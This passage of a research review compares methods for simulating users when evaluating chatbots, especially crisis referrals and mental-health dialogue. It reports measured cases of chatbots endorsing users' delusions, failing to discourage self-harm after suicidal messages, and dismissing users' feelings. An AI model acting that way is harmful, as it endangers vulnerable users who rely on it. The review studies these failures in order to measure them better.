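In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged simulators by how well they train an assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant, each against a different simulated user. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people used pairs of the trained assistants side by side for writing tasks, such as a blog post, and chose the better response at each turn.

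The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original assistant and 57.3% with the one trained against the role-playing simulator. Training against the role-playing simulator had no measurable benefit, with a win rate of 50.6% against the original. In automated tests, adding personas to the role-playing simulator helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned one. Using a larger model brought a clear improvement for the fine-tuned simulator but not for the role-playing one.

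This is good evidence that real users' messages contain something that prompts leave out, though not necessarily resistance, because real users also write less clearly and change their minds. The tasks also posed no obvious safety risk, so the 58.1% doesn't indicate how a fine-tuned simulator would behave after a crisis referral.

*Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* addresses the problem more directly. Its researchers, mostly from Slingshot AI, fine-tuned a model on up to 160,000 real sessions with the company's chatbot, Ash, and then repeated three steps.

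1. They trained a detector to tell the simulator's conversations from real ones.
2. They found the simulated messages that most affected the detector's verdict and generated eight alternatives to each.
3. They trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing alternatives, and built a new detector for the next round.

The researchers measured the share of the chatbot's messages that had a problem, such as being unclear or dismissing the user's feelings. The rate was 3.02% with real users, 3.07% to 3.31% with the fine-tuned simulators, and 0.98% to 2.54% with three simulators that were prompted but not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning therefore brought the rate close to that of real users before any adversarial training.

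Fine-tuning alone didn't fix the comparison between chatbot versions. Across 14 versions, the correlation between simulated and real problem rates was 0.53 after fine-tuning, no better than the 0.63 for one of the prompted models. After two adversarial rounds it reached 0.82. With only 14 versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.94, so the improvement is promising but uncertain. The company can't share the conversations, so outsiders will find it difficult to repeat the work.

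### Making disclosure depend on the assistant

The methods above try to make the whole user more realistic, while a disclosure gate directly controls what the user reveals and when. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for testing companion chatbots. Each persona has a list of things the user might reveal, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. The user starts with surface facts and can share feelings once the chatbot has accurately reflected what they said without judging it or rushing to give advice. Deep vulnerabilities become available only after several good exchanges in a row, and the user may still keep them private. If the chatbot lectures the user, their trust drops by one level and they start deflecting.

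The researchers tested the gate by having each persona talk to a good chatbot and to one that provoked it. A persona scored 1 if it revealed at least its feelings to the good chatbot but not to the other, 0 if the chatbot made no difference, and −1 for the reverse. In English-language conversations, an untrained model averaged 0.14 and a trained simulator averaged 0.68.

The source of the training data mattered. In a Chinese-language comparison, a simulator trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, while one trained only on artificial conversations written to follow the gate scored 0.61. Raters had judged the chatbot good in 2.28% of the real conversations, so the data contained few examples of how users respond to a good chatbot. Crisis logs could have the same weakness if the chatbots in them nearly always gave only a phone number, because the logs would contain few user reactions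 to anything better.

Real people only partly follow the gate's rules. In 999 real sessions, deep disclosures were more common after the chatbot had earned them. But when separate judges rated the chatbot and the user, earning more trust didn't clearly predict how much a person revealed overall. People may also confide in an AI more readily than the gate allows, so gating could make simulated users too guarded. At high levels of trust, the gate lowers trust more for a single bland reply than for a judgemental one, which seems particularly doubtful.

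An evaluator could extend the mechanism to referrals, for example by having the simulated user agree to call only after the assistant has addressed their fear of the police. Liu, He and colleagues didn't test this, and removed conversations involving an acute crisis from their data.

### Users who resist whatever the assistant does

A simulator that refuses everything makes assistants look less safe than they are, especially the best ones. In a hypothetical example, one assistant asks what is stopping the user from calling, while another only repeats the phone number. Both pass 95% of the time when the user accepts and 60% when the user refuses. A simulator that always refuses would give both a 60% pass rate, even if the first assistant would get more real users to accept.

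| Assistant | Real users who accept | Score with real users | Score with a simulator that accepts 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what is stopping the user | 60% | 81% | 62% |
| Repeats the number | 20% | 67% | 62% |

The better assistant loses 19 points and the other loses 5, so the real 14-point difference between them disappears. A developer who relied on this simulator would have no reason to teach an assistant to ask questions.

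Prompts can easily produce overly resistant users, because some models exaggerate their instructions. Zhu and colleagues call this "directive amplification". When the prompt described a customer as "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Customer-service scenarios with directions about mood and manner raised the rate of frustrated words from 2.1% to 16.7% for GPT-5 mini, but only from 0.9% to 1.2% for GPT-4o. The same persona can therefore be a much harsher test with one simulator model than with another.

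Removing these directions from the retail tasks increased the agent's success rate with all six simulator models, from an average of 61.4% to 68.4%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directions had made the tasks artificially hard. This is plausible given the sobbing, but they had no human customers to compare against on these tasks, so the higher rate may not be the realistic one. Other corrections can also overshoot. For example, strongly steering a model's activations towards the user's role made a simulated student express more confusion and doubt than real students do.

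Difficult users are still useful if the assistant has a fair chance of succeeding with them. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, searched for the hardest user for each customer-service task, but discarded conversations in which the user failed to provide everything the agent needed, stopped pursuing the assigned goal, or was obstructive, contradictory or excessively repetitive. With these users, the share of retail tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed in all four attempts fell from 32% to 10%.

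Hand-written difficult users often failed the same checks. With one agent, an emotional customer produced a valid conversation on the first attempt only 46% of the time, compared with 90% for the optimised users. If a test included the invalid conversations, some of the simulator's faults would be counted as the agent's. Even the valid users are close to the worst case, so the 10% success rate doesn't estimate how often the agent would succeed with ordinary customers.

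For a crisis persona, the equivalent check is to write an excellent reply that addresses the persona's reason for refusing, then see whether acceptance rises. Some personas should still refuse. But if every persona refuses as often as before, they are following a script for refusal, and the evaluator shouldn't treat the results as an average for real users.

### Tests without a free-running simulator

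Another option is to use real users' messages instead of simulated ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replays 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. A model reads a conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, then writes the next reply. A judge scores that reply, and the test returns to the original transcript for the next message.

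Replay removes the simulator's politeness, and it can include much longer histories than most simulated tests. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

But if a newer model makes a better referral, the transcript doesn't show whether the person would have accepted it, so replay can't measure the new model's acceptance rate. The new model also has to continue a conversation in which an older chatbot may already have endorsed a delusion, a situation the new model might never have created itself. Finally, replay leaves out the original products' memory features and hidden instructions.

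Comparing newer models with the original replies can also overstate their improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original chatbot messages, 86.2% of which showed delusion-related behaviour in the relevant tests. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure was 50.3%. Some improvement was likely because they had selected conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. It is therefore fairer to compare a newer model's result, such as GPT-5.4's 15.6%, with 50.3% than with 86.2%.

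A fixed script, like the one in which Nepal and colleagues' user declines every referral, gives each assistant exactly the same resistance, but it doesn't let a good reply change the user's mind. SAFE-Teen's copied conversations cover both acceptance and refusal, but they can't show how common each answer is. Replay could help with scripts too, because real refusals from logs would be better models than invented ones, though finding enough of them is difficult.

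### Reporting the results

The most useful change, which takes almost no extra work, is to publish separate scores for conversations where the user accepted help and those where the user refused. Evaluators should also plan for enough refusals to make the second score precise. If 90% of simulated users accept, 400 conversations produce only 40 refusals, and a pass rate of 58% after refusal has a margin of error of about 15 points. Assigning half of the 400 users to refuse reduces the margin to about 7 points.

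With both scores, anyone can calculate the overall result for whatever acceptance rate they consider plausible. The example below is invented.

| Assistant | Passes after acceptance | Passes after refusal | Overall if 20% accept | Overall if 70% accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 58% | 66% | 85% |
| B | 88% | 76% | 78% | 84% |

B is better unless more than about 69% of real users accept. Publishing that threshold is more helpful than one overall score because readers can decide whether the real acceptance rate is likely to be above it. The range of acceptance rates should be wide because the nearest real figure, the 22% from Koko, comes from a different kind of app. If one assistant is more persuasive than the other, the evaluator should also allow their acceptance rates to differ.

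Testing with a single simulator can hide large differences between assistants. In their experiment, Suh and colleagues trained one assistant against the role-playing simulator and another against the fine-tuned one. When tested with the role-playing simulator, the assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, respectively, so an evaluator using only that simulator would have called them equal. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5.

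Agreement about rankings isn't enough either. When Liu, He and colleagues used a prompted GPT-5.1 as the simulated user, none of 12 companion systems moved more than two places in the rankings, but every system's score rose by about half a point on the benchmark's scale. Removing the gate's details from the training data moved systems by up to three places without detectably changing their scores. They recommend reporting the rankings, the scores and how the gate behaved whenever someone replaces the simulator.

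In a safety test, the simulator's acceptance rate and goal-survival curve are the equivalent of the gate's behaviour. Evaluators should publish both with the exact prompt and model version, since the same instruction to resist can barely affect one model's simulated user but make another's sob.
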